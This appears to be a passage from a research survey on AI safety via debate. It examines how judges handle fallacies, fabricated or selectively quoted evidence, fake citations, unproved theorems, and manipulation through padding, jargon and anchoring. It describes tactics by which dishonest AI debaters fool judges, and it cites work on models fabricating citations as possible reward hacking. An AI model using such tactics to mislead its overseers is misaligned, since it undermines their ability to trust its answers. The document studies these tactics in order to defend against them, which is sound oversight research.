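| Validity | Make the reasoning valid once unstated premises are filled in | Yes, if the judge can check |
| Closure | Give up your view if your defence fails, and your doubts if your opponent's defence succeeds | No |
| Usage | Write clearly and interpret the other side accurately | Partly |

The starting-point rule fails if Alice refuses every premise Bob offers. Refusing obvious truths would gain nothing for someone who wanted to settle the question, but it lets Alice stop Bob from proving anything. The judge therefore has to decide which premises are reasonable, or make a disputed premise the subject of the next round, as the 2019 OpenAI rules did.

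The closure rule conflicts with assigned sides, since a debater who withdraws its answer has lost. It could also produce the wrong result by requiring Bob to abandon a correct answer that he defended badly.

Under the usage rule, debaters should be clear and interpret each other accurately. A judge can penalise unclear writing, but a debater has little reason to choose the kindest reading of an opponent's words. The judge can choose that reading instead. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* instructed its judges to consider each argument in its strongest form.

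### Bad arguments for true conclusions

A fallacious argument can have a true conclusion. For example, 91 is not prime, but the fact that it ends in 1 doesn't show this. A judge who rejects Alice's argument should therefore rely on the other evidence. Concluding that hospital B must be safer because her argument failed would also be a fallacy.

Singh and colleagues took fallacious comments from CoCoLoFa, a collection of comments on news articles, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write a sound argument for each comment's conclusion, using the same argument scheme. A second model, from DeepSeek, kept 655 of these arguments and rejected 128, only four of them because the conclusion had changed. This shows that a fallacious argument can often be replaced with a sound one for the same conclusion. It doesn't show that the conclusions were true, because a sound argument here means one that answers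 the scheme's critical question.

Fallacies can still be evidence about the answer if debaters who are wrong commit more of them. Suppose the judge gives Bob an even chance of being right, then finds a fallacy in his case. If debaters commit a fallacy in 50% of the debates where they are wrong and 40% of the debates where they are right, Bob's chance of being right falls only to 44%. If the rates are 50% and 10%, it falls to 17%. Benchmarks such as CoCoLoFa cannot supply these rates, because they label arguments as fallacious without establishing whether the conclusions are true.

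### Experts the judge cannot check

A rule against all appeals to authority would deprive honest debaters of some of their best evidence. Bob may know that an independent audit found hospital B safer, but have no room to reproduce it. Under such a rule, he would have to argue from raw figures that the judge may not understand. The judge should not trust every expert either, because Alice could then win by citing her television doctor.

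The judge often can't answer the critical questions alone, but Bob can ask them. He might ask what the doctor knows about surgical results at the two hospitals. Alice then has to answer, and Bob can dispute her answer. An honest debater who has cited a suitable expert should be able to answer that question, so penalising debaters for not answering it is safer than penalising them for citing an expert.

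This works only if the question matters. A dishonest debater could keep asking for more credentials, including details that no reasonable person would need. Alice could also answer Bob's question by inventing a qualification, which is a false statement that the judge needs some way to check.

### Attacks on the opponent's reliability

A personal attack can keep a discussion from reaching the opponent's argument. Oregon State University's *Ten Rules for Ethical Arguments*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of people calling George W. Bush stupid instead of discussing his policies. A judge who strictly applied a rule against personal attacks would disregard anything Bob wrote about Alice herself.

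However, the judge in an AI debate often has to take a debater's word for something. Suppose Alice summarises a report that only the debaters can see. If Bob shows that she misquoted the same report two rounds earlier, the judge has good reason to doubt her summary. Bob's attack is relevant because Alice is asking the judge to trust her. If she had asked the judge to add 13 and 9, her earlier misquotation would make no difference to the answer.

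Bob's evidence also has to count more against Alice than against himself, as evidence about what she did in this debate does. The debaters are often copies of one model, so a claim that the model frequently invents quotations counts equally against both.

A judge could require any debater who attacks their opponent's reliability to identify a particular statement and explain which later claim depends on trusting the opponent. This would stop Alice from simply calling Bob a liar. But it would make it harder for Bob to complain about a pattern of evasion, which may become clear only over several answers.

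### Treating silence as evidence

An argument from ignorance treats a claim as true because nobody has proved it false. *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (van Eemeren, 2009) uses an example from a 1981 newspaper to show how this can shift the burden of proof. A man alleges that money for something expensive must have come from somewhere, admits that he cannot prove it, and adds that it is "not my responsibility to find out". The pragma-dialectical rules give him that responsibility because he made the allegation.

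Many AI debate protocols have a convention that looks similar, which is to let unchallenged claims stand. As under Christiano's rule, an opponent's silence is stronger evidence for a claim when the opponent could have exposed an error in it.

Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and the opponent never challenges a true claim. If the opponent would expose a false claim with probability d, the probability that an unchallenged claim is true is:

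1 / (2 − d)

Silence raises the probability from 50% to 91% when d is 90%, but only to 56% when d is 20%. The inference from silence can therefore be strong for a simple sum and weak for an obfuscated argument.

The judge also needs to distinguish an unchallenged claim from one that has been challenged but not disproved. Suppose Alice says hospital B falsified its records. If Bob says nothing, the judge may give the claim some weight. If he asks for evidence and Alice has none, the claim should fail even though Bob hasn't shown that the records are accurate. Otherwise Alice could make accusations faster than Bob could investigate them.

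### Fallacies in the judge's instructions

Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023) reported in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* that fallacious arguments wrongly convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often than logical ones did, and GPT-4 69% more often. Both models are now old, and the debates were about controversial topics with no agreed answer.

More recent work has put fallacies into the judging criteria. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* reports 60 debates between different language models on six policy motions. Six AI judges, two copies each of three models, read every debate. For each point of disagreement, the judges had to quote both sides, check whether the reasoning was sound or contained fallacies such as hasty generalisation, and explain who won the point. The instructions also told them to be highly sceptical when a debater inferred a cause from a correlation.

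These instructions were more careful about unanswered arguments than the concession rule given to the debaters. Judges had to assess how strong an argument was on its own before deciding how much the lack of a reply mattered, so a weak allegation would not automatically succeed just because the opponent had ignored it.

The instructions are less clear about appeals to authority. Judges were told to consider whether a cited source was generally reliable and unbiased, but also to use nothing beyond the debate text. A judge who strictly follows the second instruction can follow the first only if the debaters discuss the source.

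All six judges agreed on the winner in 23 of the 60 debates, or 38.3%, and they split three to three in seven. Six judges deciding by coin flip would agree about 3% of the time, so the verdicts were far from random. However, the judges favoured the side opposing the motion in 71.7% of debates, for no known reason. The paper does not use these verdicts for its main findings.

The fallacy check may have contributed little to the disagreements, since the instructions also covered evidence, consistency and practical consequences. The motions also had no known correct answers. The experiment therefore cannot show whether looking for fallacies helped the judges or which side it hurt more.

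### Grading argument schemes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Debater*, turned Walton's account into a grading system. R-Debater writes speeches for formal debates by drawing on a collection of earlier ones. One component labels the schemes in each speech, choosing from arguments based on examples, experts, causes, analogies, values, good consequences and bad consequences. Another grades each use of a scheme as poor, general, good or excellent, using four criteria:

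- **Acceptability:** are the premises credible?
- **Inference and defeasibility:** does the reasoning follow the scheme and allow for exceptions?
- **Relevance:** does the scheme fit the conclusion?
- **Robustness and rhetorical clarity:** can the argument withstand objections, and is it clear?

The instructions include examples of good and bad arguments. In one bad example, a speaker sees two sick people near a factory and concludes that the factory causes every illness in the region. This argument scores "general" for acceptability and relevance and "poor" for inference and robustness. A better argument is that decades of industrial pollution have raised disease rates in nearby towns, so stricter regulation is necessary. It scores "good" or "excellent" on every criterion.

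The better argument would deserve those grades if its premise were true, but it gives no source for the disease rates. A debater who invented the figures could receive the same grades. A grader can also apply the criteria too generously. One sample answer grades inference as "good" for the claim that new technology without regulation will inevitably cause privacy risks, on the grounds that the reasoning addresses counterpoints. The claim addresses none, and "inevitably" rules out exceptions.

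Labels can be equally uncertain. Li and colleagues include the argument that if harder things are always better, then jumping off rooftops must be good. They present it as a legitimate way to expose the bad consequences of an opponent's principle. It is legitimate if the opponent said that harder is always better, but it is a straw man if the opponent was recommending difficult homework.

R-Debater's scheme labels matched human experts' labels fairly well, with a kappa of 0.72. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The grades, which a penalty would depend on, had a correlation of 0.64 with expert grades. The two measures use different scales, so they do not prove that grading is harder than labelling.

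Li and colleagues tested R-Debater on 32 Chinese tournament debates. In a version using GPT-4o mini, removing the argument schemes reduced the overall quality score from 0.831 to 0.528 and the logic score from 0.954 to 0.683. Twenty university debaters preferred R-Debater's speeches to those of three other systems in 76% of choices. The schemes seem to help a model write persuasive speeches, but neither test compared debaters defending right answers with debaters defending wrong ones.

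R-Debater also has a component that searches the opponent's case for flaws. It converts the case into short logical statements, reconstructs the reasoning, and lists contradictions, unsupported assumptions and other errors. In a debate about globalisation, it made the useful objection that moving some critical industries home is compatible with more trade elsewhere. But the system looks for flaws in whichever side it opposes, so a judge who counted the objections without testing them could penalise an honest debater whose opponent had listed many minor or mistaken ones.

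### Training models to avoid fallacies

Developers can train debaters to avoid fallacies instead of relying on a judge to penalise them. Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, using single arguments of about 5 to 20 words. They had ChatGPT write four fallacious alternatives to each of 1,968 ordinary arguments, making 7,872 fallacious examples across 13 categories.

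The models first learned to write arguments, then to prefer the ordinary ones to the fallacious ones. During the second stage, they also had to identify the type of fallacy. The combined loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, was:

preference loss + λ × classification loss

λ sets how much identifying fallacies matters. Mistakes on common fallacies counted more than those on rare ones. Faulty generalisation (drawing a broad conclusion from too few cases) made up 18% of the examples and had the largest weight.

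Mouchel and colleagues compared the results with models that had only learned to write arguments. GPT-4 checked arguments on 400 topics and found fallacies in these percentages:

| | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty generalisation | 27.5% | 7% | 23% | 9.5% |
| All other fallacies | 7% | 10% | 9.5% | 10% |
| Total | 34.5% | 17% | 32.5% | 19.5% |

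The whole improvement came from fewer faulty generalisations. Other fallacies, including appeals to emotion, became slightly more common in both models. These increases are small enough to be due to chance, but they suggest a risk that a debater trained with a penalty for one familiar fallacy may switch to another that is penalised less heavily.

Prompting models to avoid fallacies worked about as well as training them to. In a preliminary test on 100 topics, Mouchel and colleagues gave untrained models definitions of fallacies, two examples, and an instruction to avoid them. The fallacy rate fell from 55% to 21% for Llama-2 and from 38% to 18% for Mistral. The comparison with training is rough because the tests used different numbers of topics.

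The trained Llama-2 model did less well on 100 topics from Debatepedia, an online collection of debates. GPT-4 found fallacies in 45% of its arguments, down from 58% before this training, but appeals to emotion rose from 7% to 12%. The models were also writing without an opponent, so these results don't show how they would behave when a fallacy might win a debate.

The fallacy rates are only as reliable as GPT-4's labels. The majority verdict of human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 95.5% of the arguments they checked, but they saw GPT-4's answer first, which may have influenced them. Agreement among the annotators had a kappa of 0.64, equivalent to any two of them agreeing about 82% of the time. When Mouchel and colleagues classified 200 arguments themselves, they labelled more of them irrelevant than GPT-4 did, and often chose false causality where GPT-4's label was faulty generalisation.

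### Recognising a pattern and recognising a mistake

A model can score well on a fallacy benchmark by recognising an argument's scheme, such as an appeal to authority, without checking whether the argument uses it properly. Benchmarks usually contain many fallacious appeals to authority but few sound ones. Singh and colleagues had two annotators examine 183 supposedly non-fallacious texts from four benchmarks. The annotators found only three sound arguments with the same scheme as a listed fallacy. Many of the other texts were fragments, opinions or off-topic remarks.

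The sound arguments that Gemini wrote allowed Singh and colleagues to test this weakness. They measured how often four models called a text fallacious when it came from the benchmark's non-fallacious class, and when it was one of the new sound arguments:

| Model | Benchmark's non-fallacious texts | New sound arguments |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on CoCoLoFa | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
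| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

If Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged 37.6% of sound arguments, and its errors were independent, an honest debater who made three sound arguments would have about a 76% chance of being wrongly penalised at least once. Singh and colleagues warn that their rates do not predict how often a detector will make mistakes in ordinary use. The result is still worrying for debate, because good arguments often rely on experts, examples and causes, as do common fallacies.

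To find out what the models were recognising, Singh and colleagues wrote another set of arguments on the same topics using different schemes. The trained ModernBERT classifier labelled 85.9% of these arguments with the fallacy associated with their new scheme, and only 0.4% with the original fallacy. The classifier had learned to recognise patterns of argument, but not to judge whether people had used them well.

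The three general-purpose language models showed the same tendency. Sonnet 5, the more capable of the two Claude models, showed it less strongly than the other. None of them could write out its reasoning before answering, so a stronger model with time to reason might do better.

The wording of the question also mattered. The models in the table had to name a fallacy or choose "none". When Singh and colleagues instead asked only whether each text was fallacious, all three language models flagged the new sound arguments less often than the benchmark's own texts, Sonnet 5 by 7.7 percentage points and Haiku by 33.2. Asking a judge to name a fallacy may therefore encourage it to find one.

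Detectors miss real fallacies too. When ModernBERT mislabelled a fallacious CoCoLoFa comment, the label was "none" 76.9% of the time rather than another fallacy. A penalty based on its labels would let some dishonest arguments pass while punishing sound ones.

People also disagree about fallacies, more on some tasks than on others. The two annotators who sorted the 183 texts agreed on 86.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.74. They agreed less on which texts were sound arguments that had the form of a fallacy, but there were too few of these to estimate agreement reliably. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), annotators generally agreed more about fallacies than about the emotions in an argument, and AI-written emotional framing made fallacies harder for people to detect.

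Singh and colleagues also asked three other people to check 72 of the new arguments, each shown with its scheme and critical question. They confirmed 67 as sound, but ModernBERT had flagged more than half of the confirmed arguments from CoCoLoFa. The researchers had mixed in eight real fallacies; two annotators each caught seven, and the third caught six. The study had no comparison group without the critical questions, so the result doesn't establish how much the questions helped, but it gives some reason to have judges answer a specific question about an argument before labelling it.

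## Fabricated evidence and unsupported claims

Bob can ask what Alice's television doctor knows about surgery, but the judge then has to rely on the evidence Alice gives in reply. Suppose both debaters have read a safety audit that the judge cannot see. According to the audit, hospital A met the safety standard in 2019 but has failed it every year since. Alice still argues that A is the safer hospital, and she has four ways to make her case look better supported than it is.

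| Defect | Alice's example | Can software establish it? | Can Bob? | Can the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | "The auditors recommend hospital A" | Yes, if it has the audit | Not alone, since it is his word against hers | Only with the audit |
| Real quotation out of context | "Hospital A met the safety standard" | No, because the words match | Yes, by quoting the rest of the sentence | Yes, after Bob has done so |
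| Source that does not exist | A journal article that nobody wrote | Partly, by searching databases | Rarely | Only by searching |
| Bare assertion | "Hospital A has better surgeons" | It can detect that no source is given | He can ask for evidence | Yes, but not whether the claim is false |

A bare assertion differs from the others because it may be true, and an honest debater has no room to support every statement.

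### How software certifies a quotation

Most work on this problem uses debates about a passage the judge can't see, such as the science fiction stories in the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues. Each debater in that experiment could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotations from the story. The judge saw these quotations highlighted in yellow, and a side panel listed them in story order. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story in each round.

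In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate and put markers around each quotation. A program then searched the story for each marked quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation, and labelled it verified if it found an exact match and unverified if it didn't. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. A debater could avoid the check by using ordinary quotation marks instead of the markers, so the judge's prompt in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also warns against trusting quotations in ordinary marks.

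A quotation that fails the check stays in the transcript, and the judge should penalise it by giving it no weight. But Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations anyway. Removing these quotations before judging would solve this. Giving the judge the text might not, because a weakened judge in experiments by Kenton and colleagues was easily swayed by a critic that invented quotations, even though the judge could see the question and the solution.

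Even a perfect match proves only that the words are in the story. If one character asks "Dan stole the machine?", a debater can quote "Dan stole the machine." and pass the check, because the program ignores punctuation. The program also cannot detect when a character is lying.

### How accurate the judges were

In that experiment, debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy came from human debaters. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies, a difference that was not significant. The GPT-4 debaters used evidence poorly. Together they revealed 127 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for people, and 35% of the text they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

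In 2024, Khan and colleagues got better results from models. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model without access to the story chose the most persuasive one. The debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

| Judge | No arguments | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also found that model judges were most accurate when debaters could give only quotations, less accurate when debaters could also write arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. They explain that the side defending the wrong answer can lie more easily without quotations. These results are good evidence that requiring checked quotations hurts the dishonest debater more than the honest one. Although the written arguments helped the wrong side, Khan and colleagues kept them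 because people find them more natural to read.

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, other researchers trained the debaters and the judge together, which raised the judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%. The update describes an earlier version of the quotation labels. Its debaters each wrote one argument without seeing the other's, so neither could point out the other's misleading quotations.

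*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training raised a debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said debate was the only method in that study for which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy. He added that the model judge used by Khan and colleagues believed a single adviser about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it should have.

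The benefit has been harder to reproduce without a hidden passage. Michael said that Google DeepMind had found no positive results on closed-book questions, where a weaker model judged stronger ones with no text to consult. Khan and colleagues had similar trouble when Claude 2 judged GPT-4 debaters on general-knowledge tests. The missing quotation check may be only part of the reason. A judge can also answer general-knowledge questions from what it already knows, instead of depending on the debaters as it must when it cannot read the story.

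### Selective quotation

Alice's quotation "Hospital A met the safety standard" would pass the check. A rule against omission would not help, because every debater has to leave out nearly everything. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story. Alice's omission matters only if the missing words change what the quotation supports.

Bob can show this with a certified quotation of his own: "but has failed it every year since". The judge can then read the two quotations together without trusting either debater. If Alice had accused Bob of quoting misleadingly, he could also have defended himself by quoting the surrounding text.

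In consultancy, where the judge hears from a single adviser, the adviser faces no such challenge. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong verdicts among 953 human judgements. In 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. The judge could ask for contrary evidence, but if the adviser offered none, the judge could not tell whether the adviser was hiding it or none existed.

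An opponent can supply the missing evidence but often fails to. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, for instance because it depended on the whole story. Penalising weak evidence would therefore often have hurt the honest debater.

### When an honest quotation fails the check

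The Anthropic program required an exact match, so it marked a quotation as unverified even if the debater had only made a harmless copying error. This can hurt a debater who is defending the right answer, as one published transcript shows. The question was whether a character called Dan had taken another called Blote to a time machine factory or a prison. The debater defending the right answer, the prison, quoted a passage in which the two go through a barred door and Dan says that this is "where they do time", but the program marked the quotation as unverified.

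The opponent gave three verified quotations in favour of the factory and claimed that the passage contained no sign of a prison. A judge who followed the instructions would have ignored the best evidence for the right answer and trusted these quotations, which supported the wrong one.

Unverified quotations from the honest debater seem to have caused few errors in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, contributing to none of the judges' mistakes in debate and 3% of those in consultancy. The researchers also found that stronger debaters used more verified quotations, while weaker ones were more likely to use fake or inaccurate ones. A quotation that fails verification may therefore indicate a weak model rather than a dishonest one, and weak models argue for right answers as well as wrong ones.

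The judge could treat copying errors differently from invented quotations. To count fabrications, Khan and colleagues looked for quotations longer than seven words that shared no sequences of words with the story. A program could penalise only these, and replace any near match with the exact wording from the source. An honest debater who made a copying error would keep the evidence, and if a dishonest debater had deleted the word "not", the program would restore it.

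Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to give the maximum penalty for exposed lies, because honest debaters make mistakes and it can be hard to tell whether someone has lied. Judges usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie anyway. But in some debates, the dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

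### Citations that lead nowhere

Checking a citation is harder than checking a quotation, because the program has to search the published literature instead of one known text. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, needed questions that no real source could answer, so he had to show that certain works did not exist. He searched four databases for similar titles, allowing for small spelling differences, then used a language model to look for works with a similar meaning. Bob could not do this within a short speech. It would be fairer to require Alice to give enough detail for someone to find her source.

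The rule also has to allow for honest mistakes. Naboulsi treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the citation still points to the same work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different real work. For example, Bob should not lose the debate because he gave the wrong year for an audit that anyone can find.

Automatic checkers sometimes fail to confirm real sources, which favours the accuser. Naboulsi used a language model that searched the web, and its searches became less reliable while he was collecting data. It then failed to confirm some real works, so he treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper limits. Suppose a checker misses 10% of real sources, and its errors are independent. An honest debater who cites five real sources then has a 41% chance of facing at least one false accusation. A judge should therefore respond to a failed search by asking for more detail,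 not by immediately ruling against the debater.

Demanding more citations can increase fabrication. Naboulsi compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions or produce preferred answers. Across twelve open models, asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the base ones. Asking for a longer answer did not account for the whole effect. The models had 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the figure may not apply to the strongest current systems.

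Naboulsi also trained a model to choose between answers using only superficial features of their citations. It preferred the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more sources. A judge who rewards citations without checking them could make the same mistake. The experiments do not prove that rewards caused the fabrication, since the models may have been following the instruction to provide citations.

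### Controversial claims and announced deductions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued for and against each claim and could cite reference sources. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which GPT-4o was the adviser.

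The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
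| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The difference between debate and consultancy was statistically significant for mainstream judges but not for sceptical ones.

A lone adviser with sources to cite could still mislead judges. When a judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies (sessions with a lone adviser), compared with 8.6% of debates.

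Instructions can also warn debaters that they will lose points for unsupported claims and misrepresented evidence. The warning is a penalty only if someone decides which claims are unsupported and subtracts the points. The study measured the judges' accuracy, confidence and changes of belief, and the judges gave a verdict on the claim without scoring each debater's conduct. The debaters followed prompts and did not learn from the verdicts, so in a design like this a warning about deductions is just another instruction, and its effect would depend on how well GPT-4o followed it.

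The study cannot show whether such a warning helps, because it compared two debaters with one adviser, not debates with and without the warning. Measuring the warning's effect would require running the same debates both ways and counting the unsupported claims in each version. Naboulsi's results suggest counting fabricated sources too, because a debater that would lose points for an unsupported claim may invent support for it.

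### Who has to supply the evidence

The burden of proof usually falls on whoever makes a claim, but demanding evidence for every claim in a short debate would use up the space needed for the ones that matter. Michael and colleagues found that human consultants quoted 402 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for human debaters. They suggest that a consultant, who argues alone, needs a lot of evidence to be believed, whereas a debater can rely partly on the opponent not disputing a claim.

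A judge can therefore accept an uncontroversial assertion at first and ask for evidence once the opponent disputes it. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges could use their turns to tell debaters what they still had to show. If Alice cannot support her claim about the surgeons, it fails, like her allegation of falsified records. Penalising her further for making it would add little and would discourage honest debaters from stating true things they could not prove.

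A short quotation can't prove that a document never says something. If Bob says that the audit never recommends hospital A, he would have to quote the whole document to prove it. Alice needs only one sentence to prove him wrong, so the judge should ask her for it. The same rule would have suited the debate about Dan and Blote, where one quotation could have refuted the claim that nothing suggested a prison. But the honest debater's quotation had failed the check, and shifting the burden to the opponent is fair only if genuine quotations can pass.

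### Outside results in mathematics

In mathematics, debaters often rely on theorems instead of quotations. Under a strict burden-of-proof rule, the judge counts a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced outside result without proving it. The rule guards against debaters who fill a gap in their argument by citing an impressive-sounding theorem. The theorem may not exist, may differ from what the debater claims, or may require conditions that the problem does not meet.

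Suppose Alice says that 341 is prime because 2 to the power 340 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341, and cites Fermat's little theorem. The remainder is correct, but 341 is 11 × 31. The theorem says that every odd prime passes this test. Alice's argument needs the converse, that every number that passes is prime, which is false. A judge who recognises only the theorem's name may accept the argument, but Alice will fail if she has to prove the converse.

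Kenton and colleagues saw why a weak judge might need protection from unsupported claims. When they trained a solver without a critic, it came to rely heavily on mathematical shortcuts, and the judge accepted unjustified claims and assumptions. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts, but the critic learned to point out the steps the solver had skipped.

The rule would also reject correct solutions. Bob's earlier argument that 91 is not prime uses Fermat's little theorem properly, but he did not prove the theorem. If the judge considers the theorem advanced, Bob loses despite being right. He could avoid this by writing 91 = 7 × 13, but other problems have no such easy alternative. For example, the equation x¹⁰¹ + y¹⁰¹ = z¹⁰¹ has no positive whole-number solutions by Fermat's Last Theorem, but the proof is more than 100 pages long, which is too long to include in a debate.

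These rejections conflict with a verdict rule based on the final answer, such as the one Kenton and colleagues used. They measured the judge against a list of correct answers, so rejecting a right answer for an unproved theorem would count as the judge's mistake. In training, the solver would also lose reward for being right. It could respond by finding an elementary proof, or by using the theorem without naming it. The second option would make the solution harder to check, and the judge would have penalised the more open solver.

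A milder rule would require the debater to state the theorem in full and show that its conditions hold. The opponent could then dispute either part. In the debate about 341, Bob could say in one sentence that Alice had reversed the theorem, and the judge could confirm the error by multiplying 11 by 31. If the debaters disagreed about how a theorem is stated, a certified textbook quotation could settle it. Under this rule, an honest debater could use a long-established result without proving it again.

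## Length, jargon and speaking order: what sways human judges

A debater can mislead the judge with true statements and real evidence by making them seem stronger than they are. In the hospital debate, Alice could pile up detail, state simple facts in technical language, or keep returning to the figure that made the best first impression. Checking quotations and demanding evidence would not catch any of this, because she has invented nothing.

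### Padding, jargon and early impressions

Each of these defects resembles something an honest debater needs to do.

| Defect | Alice's version | Legitimate counterpart | Bob's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Gives A's death rate as 38 in 1,000, then as 3.8%, then as 962 survivors | Detail | Splits the deaths into mild and severe cases |
| Needless jargon | Calls the 38 deaths "a favourable aggregate mortality profile" | Precision | Uses "risk-adjusted mortality" for a death rate that allows for how ill the patients were |
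| Planting an early impression | Opens with the 91 deaths at B and returns to them after Bob has explained them | Emphasis | Repeats that B has the lower death rate in both groups, because Alice has not replied |

A passage is padding if the judge could delete it without losing a fact or reason that bears on the answer. Jargon is needless if ordinary words would say the same thing in about the same space. Repetition is a defect when a debater keeps judging everything by an early claim the opponent has already answered.

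To separate the effect of padding from that of detail, *Judging the Judges* (2026) added filler to some answers, cut others short, and had five language models judge them. All five preferred a complete answer to a shortened one in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o also marked down filler, whereas other models tended to favour longer answers whatever the content.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People may resist jargon and vagueness better than models do, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models, which score answers during training, preferred both far more often than human annotators did. Neither study included an opposing debater who could object.

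### Sixty-eight detective debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, an October 2026 study from Brown University, tested the effects of manipulative presentation in debates about four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Language models wrote both sides' arguments and had to keep to the facts of the story.

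Each side spoke three times, first to retell the events, then to make its accusation, and finally to rebut the other side. Each participant judged one debate and saw only that debate. They received $4.50, plus 50 cents for choosing the side that accused the culprit. Of the 400 people who finished, the researchers excluded two who failed a question about the story and 29 who read implausibly fast, leaving 369.

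Every story had one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, made by applying four interventions to each side in two versions. That gives 4 × 17 = 68 debates. The researchers changed only the manipulated side's accusation and rebuttal:

- **Anchoring:** the debater chose a point from its opening and weighed all later evidence against it.
- **Fallacies:** the debater relied on one of seven kinds of bad argument, such as a straw man or a false choice between two options.
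- **Jargon:** the debater described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
- **Verbosity:** the debater gave a second reason for its conclusion, with further facts to support it.

The verbosity intervention added a relevant second reason, so judges who found the longer case more convincing may have been responding sensibly to additional evidence. The anchoring intervention left the opening speeches unchanged, so it tested repeated emphasis more than first impressions. The jargon intervention was the cleanest test of presentation, since it changed the wording without adding evidence.

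### How far the verdicts moved

Participants chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when that side was manipulated, and 49.7% of the time when its opponent was. Half the difference, 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002), is the study's estimate of how far a manipulation moved verdicts towards the side using it. By that estimate, a manipulation would raise a debater's chance of winning from 50% to about 59%.

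The four separate estimates are much less certain:

| Intervention | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% confidence interval | p | p after correcting for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 | .315 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 | .401 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 | .401 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 | .209 |

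None of the four effects is statistically significant alone. About 75 participants saw each intervention, and the differences between the four are well within what chance would produce (p = .956). The experiment is good evidence that the interventions worked as a group, but it does not establish that jargon or any other single one did. Verbosity, the intervention that least resembles a defect, had the largest estimated effect.

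In ordinary debates, participants chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than when the first speaker was manipulating. When the second speaker manipulated, that side's share of verdicts rose from 29.2% to 50.3%. Manipulation may therefore have helped only second speakers, but just 72 people judged ordinary debates, so the 70.8% could easily be ten points too high or too low.

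Participants identified the culprit about 51% of the time in both ordinary and manipulated debates, no better than guessing. The researchers gave the manipulations equally often to the right side and the wrong side, so the gains cancelled out and accuracy did not fall. The manipulations would lower accuracy if dishonest debaters used them more often or more skilfully. The study does not show whether dishonest debaters would do so, because its debaters were told to use these tactics and had not learned them by trying to win.

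### Debates chosen because they worked

The researchers screened the manipulated debates before showing any to participants. Six language models judged each one and the ordinary debate about the same story. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, the researchers generated a new version and repeated the test.

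The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of examples that had already swayed a model, not how much ordinary jargon or repetition sways people. This may be more relevant to AI debate, because training also favours whatever sways the judge. A trained debater would have many more attempts than the Brown researchers made, and could adapt to a particular judge.

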